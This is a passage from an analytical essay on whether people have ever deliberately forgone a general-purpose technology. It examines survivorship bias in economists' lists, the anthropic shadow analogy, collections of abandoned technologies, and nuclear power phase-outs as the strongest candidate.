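If the 2005 list is taken strictly, d is zero, because its definition requires eventual wide use. The criteria also exclude technologies that are merely new. When Rogers and Luccioni applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, they found that most economic activities did not yet use the models and that it was too early to tell what the spillovers would be. They advised against classing the models with the printing press until researchers could assess their adoption. That was reasonable in 2023, but a lasting ban that year would have kept the models off the list permanently, just as a ban in 1950 would have kept computers off it.

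The compilers applied their definition a little loosely. They included nanotechnology, which was not yet widely used in 2005, so a technology can sometimes make the list because it is expected to be widely used. It is unclear whether nanotechnology would have stayed on the list after a ban.

Even a historian willing to list more technologies would have few records to work from. The book finds only two general-purpose technologies between the thirteenth and eighteenth centuries, and one is the three-masted sailing ship. *Ships, shipping, technological change and global economic growth, 1400-1800* (Unger, 2023) calls its emergence the great invention of medieval and Renaissance maritime history. Yet historians don't know exactly when or where shipbuilders first combined its parts. The ship existed by 1400 but still could not compete with many older designs. If a king had suppressed it then,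 a historian today might know of an odd Iberian vessel with an extra mast, but would have no reason to connect it with world trade.

A technology enters the record as forgone only if somebody notices it and recognises that people chose to stop it. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on technological restraint, argues that both steps go wrong. Proposed but unbuilt technologies tend to survive as "obscure footnotes", while people vividly remember the failures of arms control. And when a government did drop a promising technology because of its risks or costs, later observers often assume that it could never have worked. If historians noticed a quarter of the stopped technologies and correctly classified two-fifths of those, d would be 0.1. These fractions are invented, and better ones would have to come from real cases.

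### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats the 24 entries as separate tests of whether people will give up a technology, but they are not independent. As Bekar and colleagues point out, computers and electricity made biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics possible, and each of these three now contributes to the others. A society that had already electrified its cities was hardly making a separate decision when it accepted the computer. If the 24 entries contain only as much information as 12 independent ones, the bound on q rises from 12 to 22 per cent. The likelihood ratio then falls from 212 to about 15 if every case is on record, and from 1.8 to 1.3 if one in ten is.

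Using a single stopping rate for all of history is another simplification. The entries span about ten thousand years, and for most of that time no one could have stopped a technology worldwide, or even heard of it in time to try. Only seven of the 24 entries are from the twentieth century. Anyone who thinks modern states differ from Bronze Age ones in their ability to regulate should give those seven most of the weight. With seven cases and none stopped, the bound on q is 35 per cent, again before any correction for selection.

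The record also depends on whether the unit is the world or a single country. With the world as the unit, a technology counts as forgone only when everybody gives it up, so a technology that one region gave up and another kept doesn't count. Suppose ten countries could each have developed a technology, and each independently had an even chance of refusing it. All ten would refuse it about once in a thousand times. The worldwide record could therefore show no forgone technologies even if individual countries often refused them. Real countries copy and fear one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and the true figure could be much higher or lower than one in a thousand. A proposal for a national moratorium should be judged by the record of countries, and a proposal for a treaty that binds everyone by the worldwide record, which is the harder test.

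The stopping rate leaves out stopped technologies that would have come to nothing anyway, but a search of the archives would include them. Suppose the search found ten stopped projects with enthusiastic backers. Adding all ten to the 24 would put the stopped share at 29 per cent, the figure a supporter of a pause will be tempted to report. If only three of the ten would have spread, the share would be 11 per cent.

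Economists also miss some technologies that did spread. The laser is a general-purpose technology by the criteria of Bekar and colleagues, but it has no entry of its own among the 24. The calculation can easily allow for such omissions, because q depends only on how likely a stopped technology is to be listed compared with a successful one. If economists list half of the successes, a 0.05 chance of listing a stopped technology has the same effect as a 0.1 chance would if they listed all of them.

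These omissions affect the argument in different directions. The clean list is weaker evidence than the tables suggest because the cases are not independent and the world changes. But it is also unclear which stopped technologies had real potential, so a careless search could find false exceptions to the no-precedent claim. Accounting for these omissions would not restore the ratio of 212, which requires both 24 independent cases and a complete record.

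### The anthropic shadow

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases by how they turned out and then using them to learn how such cases turn out. It is a problem in other fields too, and researchers who estimate the risk of human extinction have arrived at the same formula. They look at how often asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions struck in the past, but nobody would be alive to find the traces of a catastrophe that had killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave this blind spot its name.

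Ćirković and colleagues write P for the probability of a catastrophe and Q for the probability that humanity survives one. The probability that people alive afterwards have a catastrophe in their past is then PQ / (1 − P + PQ), which is the formula for q with P in place of r and Q in place of d. In their example, P is one half and Q is one tenth. People alive afterwards would find a catastrophe in their past one time in 11, so the true probability is 5.5 times the rate in the record. Likewise, if people had stopped half of all potential general-purpose technologies and economists recognised one in ten of those, stopped technologies would make up one entry in 11. When Q is zero, which corresponds to d = 0, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in probabilities drawn from history.

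Maas recommends that people allow for the missing record of restraint in the same way they allow for the anthropic shadow. This comparison gives defenders of the no-precedent claim a reply, because the anthropic shadow may not be a real bias.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it is not. He imagines Jack, who belongs to the latest of many generations and wants to know how often supervolcanoes erupt. Some eruptions kill all life, so Jack could never find one of those in his past. Given that he survived, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than the true rate would predict. But his survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, since frequent ones would probably have included a fatal one. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so with a long enough record Jack can trust the frequency he observes. On this view, the factor of 5.5 correctly describes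 what survivors who already know the true rate should expect to find, but it is the wrong correction for estimating that rate from the record alone.

Thomas's own examples show why a defender can't say the same of technologies and trust a record with no stopped ones in it. He contrasts Jack with David, who seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet and observes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. David has learned next to nothing about the diet, because he could have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. Economists who compiled lists of general-purpose technologies were in David's position. They looked for technologies that had spread, and they would have found some even if people had stopped most of the others.

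Jack knows how many generations there have been, and that every one of them had to get through without a fatal eruption, but nobody knows how many potential general-purpose technologies there have been. If somebody could show that there were exactly 24 and that all of them spread, the list would be strong evidence that people don't stop such technologies, and the recording probability would no longer matter. But the list would look the same if there were 30 and six had been stopped, a stopping rate of 20 per cent.

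The analogy also fails because a fatal catastrophe would remove the observer, while a stopped technology removes only an entry from a list and leaves the economist and the archives in place. Much of Thomas's paper is about what people may infer from their own existence, but the technology case is ordinary survivorship bias. The objection to the no-precedent argument therefore stands whether or not Thomas is right about volcanoes.

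It also means that people can look for what is missing. This is easier for historians of technology than for people who study extinction, since cancelled projects often leave paperwork. Ćirković and colleagues consider the craters of the Moon, where erosion is far weaker than on Earth, but scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, look for a limit on the frequency of cosmic catastrophes that isn't biased by the observers' own survival. Thomas explains that their method uses the age of the Earth. If planet-destroying events were frequent, observers would most likely live on planets that formed early, with time for life to evolve before the next disaster. The Earth formed late, so they concluded with 95 per cent confidence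 that such events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart.

Thomas also describes a sound version of David's study, in which David picks his ten people at random while they are young and they all live to 100. Their survival is then good evidence for the diet, because he would have seen any early deaths. The equivalent for technologies is to list the candidates first and then follow each one to its outcome. If none of 24 technologies chosen that way had been forgone, a ratio close to 212 would be justified.

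## Listing candidates without hindsight

A historian could run such a study by choosing a past date and drawing up the list from documents written before it. The steps would be:

1. Fix a date, such as 1970, and choose candidates only from documents of that time or earlier.
2. Collect every technology that informed people expected most industries to use, under an entry rule agreed in advance (two independent sources making the prediction, say).
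3. Follow each candidate to the present, and record whether it spread and where.
4. For each one that did not spread, record why: people chose to stop it, it cost too much, it did not work, or something else did the job better.

The date has to be old because general-purpose technologies take decades to show what they can do. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) point out in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* that electricity brought most of its productivity gains long after its first uses in street lighting and street railways. A study that began in 2010 would count many young technologies as failures. Repeating the exercise for several dates would also help, since a list made in 1950 might well omit the computer, while one made in 1970 would include it.

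Cost is the hardest reason to classify, because cancelled projects are often over budget and a government that wants to stop one for other reasons can usually blame the cost. A workable test is to count a technology as forgone only if the people who stopped it still believed it would be worth the money, but stopped it because it was dangerous or unpopular. If they had concluded that it would never pay, it counts as a disappointment instead.

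A technology can also stall when nobody has rejected it and nothing has gone wrong with it. *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology* (Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham, 2007) describes an economic model in which a new general-purpose technology becomes productive only after other people have invented enough things to go with it. Inventors do this work only if they expect the technology to spread. If they don't, the few firms that invested early fail, and the economy keeps its existing technology. Historians need a separate category for such cases, or they will have to misclassify them as choice or technical failure.

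### Where to look for old expectations

Expert forecasts are the most direct evidence of what people expected. But forecasters often stood to gain from being believed, and they usually suffered little when a forecast was wrong.

Government programmes are more reliable in this respect, because officials had to explain what they hoped to get for the money they committed, and the programmes tend to leave records when they end. In the early 1990s, as Maas recounts in Verfassungsblog, the US defence research agency DARPA cut off a ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. A historian can look up both what the agency wanted and what it said when it stopped. But governments fund weapons and prestige projects more readily than better factory equipment, so a list based on their programmes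 will contain too many military technologies.

Patents are dated, and nobody revises them with hindsight, but they record inventions and contain little information about use. Researchers usually judge how broadly a patent mattered by the later patents that cite it, and Goldfarb and colleagues note that these citations mean little until about a decade has passed. For a stopped technology, waiting does not solve the problem, because stopping it also prevents most of the later inventions that would have cited its patents.

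Job advertisements show which skills firms will pay for, and they show a technology spreading sooner than patents do. But a technology that never left the laboratory appears in hardly any advertisements, and the data Goldfarb and colleagues used start in 2010, too recently for anyone to know how most of the technologies will turn out. For a list dated 1970, nearly all the candidates would have to come from forecasts and government programmes, with patents as a check.

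### Attempts to identify them early

Economists have tried to recognise general-purpose technologies before they spread, and nanotechnology, which works with matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, was one of their first tests. Youtie and colleagues used an index that the economists Bronwyn Hall and Manuel Trajtenberg had proposed for patents. It takes the share (s) of a patent's later citations that come from each class of technology, squares the shares, adds them up and subtracts the total from 1:

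G = 1 − Σs²

If all the citations come from one class, the patent scores 0. If they come equally from five classes, it scores 0.8.

Youtie and colleagues compared US nanotechnology patents from 1990 to 1993 with patents for drugs, which economists don't regard as general-purpose, and for computers. When they sorted the citations by US patent classes, nanotechnology scored 0.60 to 0.62, drugs 0.38 to 0.39, and computers 0.61. When they used international classes, nanotechnology scored 0.58 to 0.64 and computers 0.40 to 0.45. They report that nanotechnology scored higher than computers in every comparison, but in their own figures computers scored slightly higher on US classes in 1992 and 1993. A safer conclusion is that nanotechnology did at least about as well as computers and much better than drugs.

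They also checked whether the index picks out computing in its early years. Software patents from 1975 to 1979 scored between 0.63 and 0.68, while patents in general scored 0.49. This result is encouraging, but the scores depend on citations made later, so nobody could have calculated them in 1979. *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology* (Graham and Iacopetta, 2014) extended the work to patents from 1975 to 2006 and again found wide adoption and many follow-on inventions. In its data, other fields were significantly more likely to cite nanotechnology patents than to cite information technology patents.

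Goldfarb and colleagues used job advertisements to reach a different conclusion about nanotechnology. They studied the 21 technologies that appeared both on the consulting firm Gartner's annual "hype cycle" lists between 1995 and 2019 and as skills in a database of 202 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. For each technology, they measured the number and share of advertisements that were for research jobs, and how evenly both the research jobs and the advertisements as a whole were spread across industries. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data, came at or near the top on all of these measures in 2019, together with a group of related data skills. Nanotechnology was near the bottom for spread across industries, and they judged it unlikely to become general-purpose in its current form.

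Some of the disagreement probably arises because patents show that inventors in many fields built on nanotechnology, while job advertisements show whether firms in many industries wanted people who knew it. Youtie and colleagues had warned that citation measures may favour technologies close to basic science, whatever their economic effects. Employers may also ask for the same knowledge under other names, such as materials science. A historian compiling candidates could reasonably include nanotechnology because of the patents and still note that, judging by the job advertisements, it had not yet spread widely under its own name.

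The results from the job data also depend heavily on the date. In 2010, telecommunications was the only one of the 21 technologies that looked general-purpose, and it was already mature. Machine learning would not have qualified, because its commercial promise became clear only in 2012. That year, a program based on deep learning, a technique that uses many-layered neural networks, won an image-recognition contest. If machine learning had been banned in 2010, a historian relying on job advertisements would not count it as a forgone general-purpose technology.

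More recent work on patents gives little reason to expect that better statistics will solve this. In *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026) studied 201,710 new combinations of patent categories that first appeared between 2002 and 2022, and grouped them by how later inventors reused them. They then tried to predict each combination's group from seven features visible in its first year. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.914, but the calendar year alone scored 0.874, so most of the success came from knowing when a combination appeared. When they grouped the combinations by their first-year features instead, the groups matched the later patterns of reuse barely better than chance. These combinations are far smaller developments than electricity, so the evidence is indirect,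 but it suggests that technologies that look alike when they first appear often develop quite differently.

Drawing a boundary around a technology is difficult too. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applied four definitions of AI to American patents from 1990 to 2019. Of the 732,000 patents that met at least one definition, only 1.4 per cent met all four. AI still looked general-purpose under each definition, which makes that conclusion more robust than if it rested on only one. For a technology that people dropped early, with perhaps a few hundred patents, the choice of definition could easily determine whether it looked general-purpose.

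Two recent papers tentatively support classing generative AI as a general-purpose technology. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, written for the OECD, find that it appears to have the defining characteristics, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, call the evidence suggestive. Both papers appeared more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, when the technology was already spreading. Even then, estimates of adoption varied widely. Baily and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which about 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026, and a McKinsey survey, weighted towards large companies, in which 88 per cent did in late 2025.

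*Cosmos 1.0* (2025) scores emerging technologies by how often they appear across Wikipedia articles. Its stated limitations include a time lag and a focus on popularity over impact. It would be the least useful of these attempts to a historian of technological restraint. Few articles mention a technology that somebody stopped in 1965, so an index of this kind would reproduce the survivorship bias of the economists' lists.

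### Two collections of abandoned technologies

Maas collects technologies that people delayed or dropped. He argues that there are probably more cases than we know of. Some decisions left no public record, and other technologies are so absent from modern life that nobody thinks to ask whether they were ever a real option. People also tend to assume that a dropped technology could never have worked.

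That last habit would count deliberate choices as technical failures, so each case should be classified from what the decision-makers wrote before they stopped. But the people Maas criticises are sometimes right, since he accepts that in some of his cases the decision-makers did think the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, whether or not they were correct. In others the cause was infighting, political instability or diplomatic haggling, and he finds real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". A committee that kills a promising project out of rivalry has still forgone it, but its decision is weak evidence about whether societies can hold back on purpose.

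In online comments about the project, Maas says his list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis. He rated the cases on how strong the restraint was and how well it transfers to advanced AI, and he calls these ratings subjective.

The sixteen numbered groups of examples in his essay give some idea of how many such cases involve general-purpose technologies. Six groups are delays, and ten are technologies that people abandoned or never pursued. Eight of the sixteen are weapons or other military programmes, from the Tokugawa shoguns' 250-year ban on firearms to a ten-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller. Another four had narrow uses, such as English sawmills, which people neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

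The electric car is harder to classify. It held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s before petrol cars overtook it. Maas attributes this to taste, since buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Either way, the motor car went on to transform the economy, so the electric car lost to another version of a technology that spread.

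Three of the sixteen had a plausible claim to very wide use: a planned Soviet computer network, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, and early neural networks, the approach behind most of today's AI. The last two are episodes in the history of AI, which was developed anyway, and they are awkward examples for a supporter of a pause. Maas suggests that neural networks may have lost decades because early hardware choices favoured a rival approach, by accident rather than through restraint. DARPA did choose to end its programme, but AI research continued elsewhere.

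The same proportion of 160 would be 30 cases. This is only a rough estimate, because Maas picked his examples for an essay on strategically promising technologies, and the rest of the list may be more or less military than those examples.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is a similar collection by a research group that studies how AI may develop. Most of it consists of cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology and held back out of concern for harms that would mostly fall on others. The group has investigated three, with rough estimates of what was at stake:

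- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the necessary experiments.
- Nuclear power would have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and thousands of lives, to countries that turned away from it.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

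Of these, only nuclear power is a serious candidate for a general-purpose technology. Geoengineering might be worth far more money, but other industries would not build their products with it. AI Impacts selects technologies for their value, not their generality.

The collection has eleven more entries that the group considers plausible but has not investigated. Nanotechnology, genetic engineering of humans and genetically modified organisms could each belong to a general-purpose technology. Most of the others are narrower, such as airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Across the whole collection, four of the fourteen entries could plausibly belong to a general-purpose technology, two of them in biotechnology. Some entries may also not be cases of forgoing, because Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says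 the project looks at actors who merely showed hesitation or caution as well as those who chose not to go ahead.

Neither collection can give a stopping rate. AI Impacts finds cases for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature for instances of restraint. The project therefore has the opposite problem from the economists, who looked for technologies that had spread. Such a collection can show that people sometimes turn down valuable technologies, but measuring how often they do would also require the candidates that nobody turned down.

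### Nanotechnology, biotechnology and fuel cells

Nanotechnology easily passes the entry rule for any date after about 2000. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* popularised it in 1986. In 2000 the White House announced a national initiative that it said would lead to the next industrial revolution, and in 2003 Congress passed a law to fund research. Youtie and colleagues add that the American, European and Japanese patent offices had each created a special category for nanotechnology.

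These people did not all expect the same thing. Drexler had in mind molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products molecule by molecule. The field instead produced mostly materials, coatings and instruments, along with ever smaller features on computer chips, and nobody gave these up. Nanotechnology is in nearly every industry if chips count as part of it, but otherwise its reach is more modest, as the job advertisements suggest.

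Molecular manufacturing never arrived, and AI Impacts may have it in mind when it lists nanotechnology among the technologies that scientists and governments resisted. But the reason it never arrived is disputed. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued publicly in the early 2000s that Drexler's machines could not work, and Drexler replied that they could. If officials declined to fund the machines because they believed Smalley, they made a technical judgement, possibly a mistaken one. If they thought the machines would work and feared the consequences, molecular manufacturing would be among the most important forgone technologies. It should be listed as "unclear" until someone establishes the officials' reason from their papers.

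Whether a technology counts as a candidate can depend on the date chosen, as biotechnology shows. Bekar and colleagues cite a 1997 book as early recognition of its potential, more than twenty years after scientists first spliced DNA. By then the technology was well under way and nobody was proposing to abandon it. The researchers' pause came in 1974, when the technology was new, so whether that pause involved a candidate depends on what informed people expected at the time. A historian would have to look for forecasts from that year and could not rely on the industry's later success instead.

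Biotechnology as a whole went ahead, but people have restrained parts of it. Farmers in the United States plant genetically modified varieties on most of their maize and soybean land, while in 2015 more than half of the European Union's member states opted out of growing such crops. The seeds worked and were for sale, so these states chose not to grow them, though European farmers kept feeding imported modified soy to their animals.

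The limits on human germline editing are closer to a worldwide refusal. Many countries prohibit it, and a court imprisoned a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. The method is not yet reliable enough for most doctors to want it, so it is hard to tell how much of the refusal is about safety and how much is about principle. Germline editing is also only one medical use of gene editing, which researchers use freely in plants, animals and the treatment of patients. Like the ban on blinding lasers, both limits restrict an application and leave the technology in use.

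Hydrogen fuel cells, which turn hydrogen into electricity, are the simplest of the three cases. According to Bekar and colleagues, low efficiency had held them back as of 2018. No major government banned them, and carmakers and public agencies kept spending money on them. That is good evidence that the technology disappointed, because people who wanted it to succeed were still trying. There may also have been a coordination problem, since drivers won't buy hydrogen cars until there are filling stations, which companies won't build until there are enough drivers to use them, but that isn't a decision to do without fuel cells.

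| Technology or part | Outcome | Forgone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoscale materials and chips | In use | No |
| Molecular manufacturing | Never built | Unclear, because scientists disputed whether it could work |
| Biotechnology as a whole | Spread after a short pause | No |
| Genetically modified crops | Common in some countries, rare in others | In some countries, as one application |
| Human germline editing | Widely prohibited | Largely, so far, as one application |
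| Hydrogen fuel cells | Not efficient enough by 2018 | No, they disappointed |

None of the three technologies was forgone as a whole. If a supporter of a pause cited all three as lost general-purpose technologies, the claim would be false for fuel cells, unproven for molecular manufacturing, and true only for parts of biotechnology.

### Correcting for hype

Goldfarb and colleagues name six other recent technologies that scholars had proposed as general-purpose: machine learning, cloud computing, blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing and the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet). By 2019 the job advertisements supported classifying machine learning and, with reservations, cloud computing as general-purpose. The other four looked unlikely to qualify in their current form. Firms were still developing all four, so none had been forgone, but a historian who treated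 every failed prediction as a lost technology would count four. Some of the four may also spread later, as machine learning did after its poor results in 2010.

Some technologies that people stopped may have been hyped and would have come to nothing anyway, so counting them all overstates how often people stop technologies that would have spread. In an invented example, a historian finds 60 candidates. People deliberately stopped 12, and of the 48 they left alone, 16 spread and 32 came to nothing. Counting all 12 stopped technologies alongside the 16 that spread gives a stopping rate of 12 in 28, or 43 per cent. But only a third of the candidates left alone spread. If the stopped ones were equally promising, about four of them would have spread, and the true rate is 4 in 20, or 20 per cent.

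Dividing the 12 stopped candidates by all 60 gives the same answer more quickly. Overrated technologies don't distort the estimate as long as the historian keeps the ones that failed without being stopped in the total. They distort it badly when a list includes the overrated technologies that somebody stopped and leaves out the rest, which is a risk for any list built by searching for restraint.

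The calculation assumes that people stop strong and weak candidates equally often, which may not be true. Officials probably find it easier to cancel a project that is going badly. If only one of the 12 stopped technologies would have spread, the stopping rate is 1 in 17, or 6 per cent. But people may be most inclined to stop a technology when its power frightens them, and if eight of the 12 would have spread, the rate is 8 in 24, or 33 per cent. Counting cannot show which rate is closer to the truth, because that depends on what the stopped technologies could have done. The most informative candidates are therefore those that people had used for years before turning against them, and nuclear power is the obvious example.

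## Testing the strongest candidate: nuclear energy

Nuclear energy comes closer than any other candidate to contradicting the no-precedent claim. Officials once expected it to power ships, aircraft and whole industrial cities, and several countries have since shut down working reactors. At least one economist has classed it as a general-purpose technology. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, a lecture on how military spending contributed to American industry, Ruttan (2006) names six such technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. Other lists omit nuclear power, including the 24-entry list in the 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, which does include electricity.

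### Ruttan's case

Ruttan credits all six technologies with a "pervasive impact" on products and productivity in many American industries. But he describes only how nuclear power began and why it stalled, and he shows it entering only one industry, electricity. Physicists led by Enrico Fermi first controlled a nuclear chain reaction in 1942, while working on the atomic bomb. In 1950 the US Navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine, and that choice led to the first American commercial plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. By the mid-1960s the industry had stopped experimenting with other types of reactor. The electricity companies did little nuclear research because they assumed that a reactor was just another way to boil water. A year before the lecture, Ruttan (2005) argued in *Military Procurement and Technology Development* that nobody would have developed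 nuclear power at all without military money.

Ruttan explains nuclear power's failure slightly differently in his two papers. In both, he says that worries about safety, health and the environment unexpectedly halted its expansion by the end of the 1970s. But in the 2005 paper he says the reactors of the 1960s stopped being commercially viable partly because of engineering and cost and partly because of safety, while in the 2006 lecture he blames mostly engineering and cost. By then he doubted that any new energy technology, including nuclear, would cut costs enough to make electric power a leading source of growth again. The electric power industry had supplied close to half of American productivity growth from the early 1920s to the late 1950s.

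Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, could not see how nuclear energy was a general-purpose technology when it supplied only 20 per cent of American electricity and 8 per cent of the country's energy. This is a fair objection to Ruttan's list, which also changed between versions. The book Brauer reviewed includes mass production, which the lecture omits, and the 2005 paper has a joint entry for "nuclear energy and electric power". Ruttan's list is therefore weak evidence that nuclear power ever became a general-purpose technology, but there is much better evidence that informed people expected it to become one.

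### What became of each expected use

Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated US nuclear power, spoke of electricity "too cheap to meter". Pope's *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* lists other expectations, including nuclear aircraft and cargo ships, fresh water from the sea, and canals dug with nuclear explosives. In 1968 Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, proposed a "Nuplex", a group of large reactors supplying electricity and heat to surrounding factories. These expectations easily meet the entry rule for a candidate.

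Electricity was the only one of these uses to grow large. President Nixon predicted in 1973 that reactors would generate half of America's electricity by 2000, but they supply about a fifth. The aircraft never flew under nuclear power, and the American project ended in 1961 (Di Nucci 2019, *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*). The crew's shielding was very heavy, and long-range missiles were taking over the bombers' job, so the project was a technical failure followed by replacement.

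Nuclear propulsion had mixed success in ships. Di Nucci reports that the United States dropped early plans for nuclear surface ships in the 1950s to pay for civilian power stations, so it was choosing between two nuclear projects. The navy later built nuclear aircraft carriers, and Russia still runs nuclear icebreakers. The American cargo ship *Savannah* sailed from 1962 to 1971, but it cost too much to run, and hardly anyone built another nuclear cargo ship. Nuclear desalination worked on a small scale. A Soviet reactor on the Caspian Sea supplied a city with fresh water from 1973 to 1999, but few places copied it.

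Excavation is the only one of these non-electric uses that people gave up largely because of its dangers. The American programme ran from 1957 to 1977 and the Soviet one from 1965 to 1988. The explosions moved a great deal of earth, but they also spread radioactive material, which residents opposed and the 1963 test-ban treaty restricted. But excavation is a narrow use, and most of the non-electric uses failed because of cost or engineering problems, so together they do not amount to a general-purpose technology that people turned down.

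### How far building slowed

American electricity companies ordered 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, but none after 1978. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts 259 orders in all, of which the buyers cancelled 124, nearly half. By 1983, according to Power Magazine's *The Big Picture*, companies had spent about $10 billion on projects they later scrapped.

Costs had risen steeply by then. Ruttan says that inflation-adjusted construction costs for plants of similar size quadrupled in little more than a decade. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026), a consultancy's sceptical survey, reports that 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost 2.1 to 3.8 times their first estimates. Recent Western plants have done no better. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, roughly 2.5 times their budget.

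Nuclear power has declined as a share of the world's electricity but has not disappeared. According to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, but this was only about 9 per cent of the world total, down from around 17 per cent in the mid-1990s. The association represents the industry, but its opponents use nearly the same figures. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026), an anti-nuclear campaigner's summary of the annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report, gives 8.8 per cent in 2025 and a peak of 17.5 per cent in 1996. It also lists 73 reactors under construction in mid-2026, half of them in China, compared with 234 in 1979. Outside China, nuclear output has fallen by 14 per cent since 2006.

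### Countries that gave it up, and some that changed their minds

Nuclear energy's world share could fall simply because other sources grow faster. National decisions to ban or close reactors are better evidence of restraint.

| Country | Decision against nuclear power | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Voters rejected a finished plant in 1978, and it never opened | Still without nuclear power |
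| Italy | Referendums in 1987, last reactor closed in 1990 | Lower house passed an enabling law in June 2026 |
| Belgium | Phase-out law in 2003 | Parliament repealed the law in May 2025 |
| Germany | Phase-out decided in 2011, last reactors closed in 2023 | No nuclear power |
| Japan | Suspended all 54 reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 | Some reactors running again |
| Taiwan | Phase-out completed in 2025 | Possible reversal under way |

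Germany is the clearest case. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that reactors supplied about a fifth of German electricity in 2010. Angela Merkel's government had just decided to run them for longer, so it evidently thought they were worth the money. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the government cancelled the extensions within three days and committed within three months to closing every reactor by 2022.

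AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The gain from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth $0.2 billion. These figures were calculated later, and people who fear a rare catastrophe may reasonably give it more weight than it gets in an average. But the figures suggest that Germany gave up something valuable, and not because the reactors had failed.

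Japan came closer to a pause. Its reactors had produced about 30 per cent of the country's electricity, and within roughly a year of the Fukushima accident it had suspended all of them for inspection. Only 12 were operating again by February 2024. A rich country thus went without a technology it depended on, at considerable cost, and later resumed part of its use.

Decisions to phase out nuclear power do not always last. Belgium repealed its phase-out law the same year it closed three reactors. Taiwan began a possible reversal soon after completing its phase-out (nuclear-news, *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out*, 2026). Large technology companies are also buying nuclear electricity for their data centres. Microsoft has a 20-year contract for the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 and is due to restart in late 2027.

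Countries have so far promised more nuclear capacity than they have begun to build. Thirty-eight have endorsed a pledge, first made in 2023, to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (Quiggin, 2026), a sceptical review by an economist, found that the pledge had led to only one final investment decision, at Sizewell C in England, though construction also began in Canada and Hungary in the year to mid-2026. The World Nuclear Association counts 11 reactors on which construction started in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia.

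### Why the building stopped

Germany's reason for pulling back from nuclear power is on the public record, but people still argue about why the United States, which had led the world in building reactors, pulled back too. That reason determines whether the United States forwent nuclear power or found that it fell short of expectations.

The timing suggests that accidents were not the original cause. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People living nearby received, on average, less radiation than they would get from natural background sources in two days, but the accident held the country's attention. Regulators had already cut the number of construction permits they granted from 23 in 1974 to two in 1979, and companies had stopped ordering reactors. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between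 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, and that the industry already faced serious economic obstacles.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reply that this leaves most of the cancellations unexplained. Companies abandoned only three reactors in mid-construction before the accident, but 32 between 1980 and 1984. Poberejsky and Gex estimate the accident's effect with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to approximate the United States without the accident. They conclude that the country could have had 200 more reactors today and nuclear power could have supplied about 94 per cent of its electricity.

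The estimate of about 200 additional reactors is hard to believe. Even if companies had built every reactor they ever cancelled, before or after the accident, the United States would have had only 124 more. The rest would have needed new orders, and orders had stopped the year before the accident. Other countries are also a poor guide to what American companies would have done, since France had little fossil fuel while the United States had plenty of coal. However, the accident may well have frightened people in the comparison countries too, which would make the method understate its effect.

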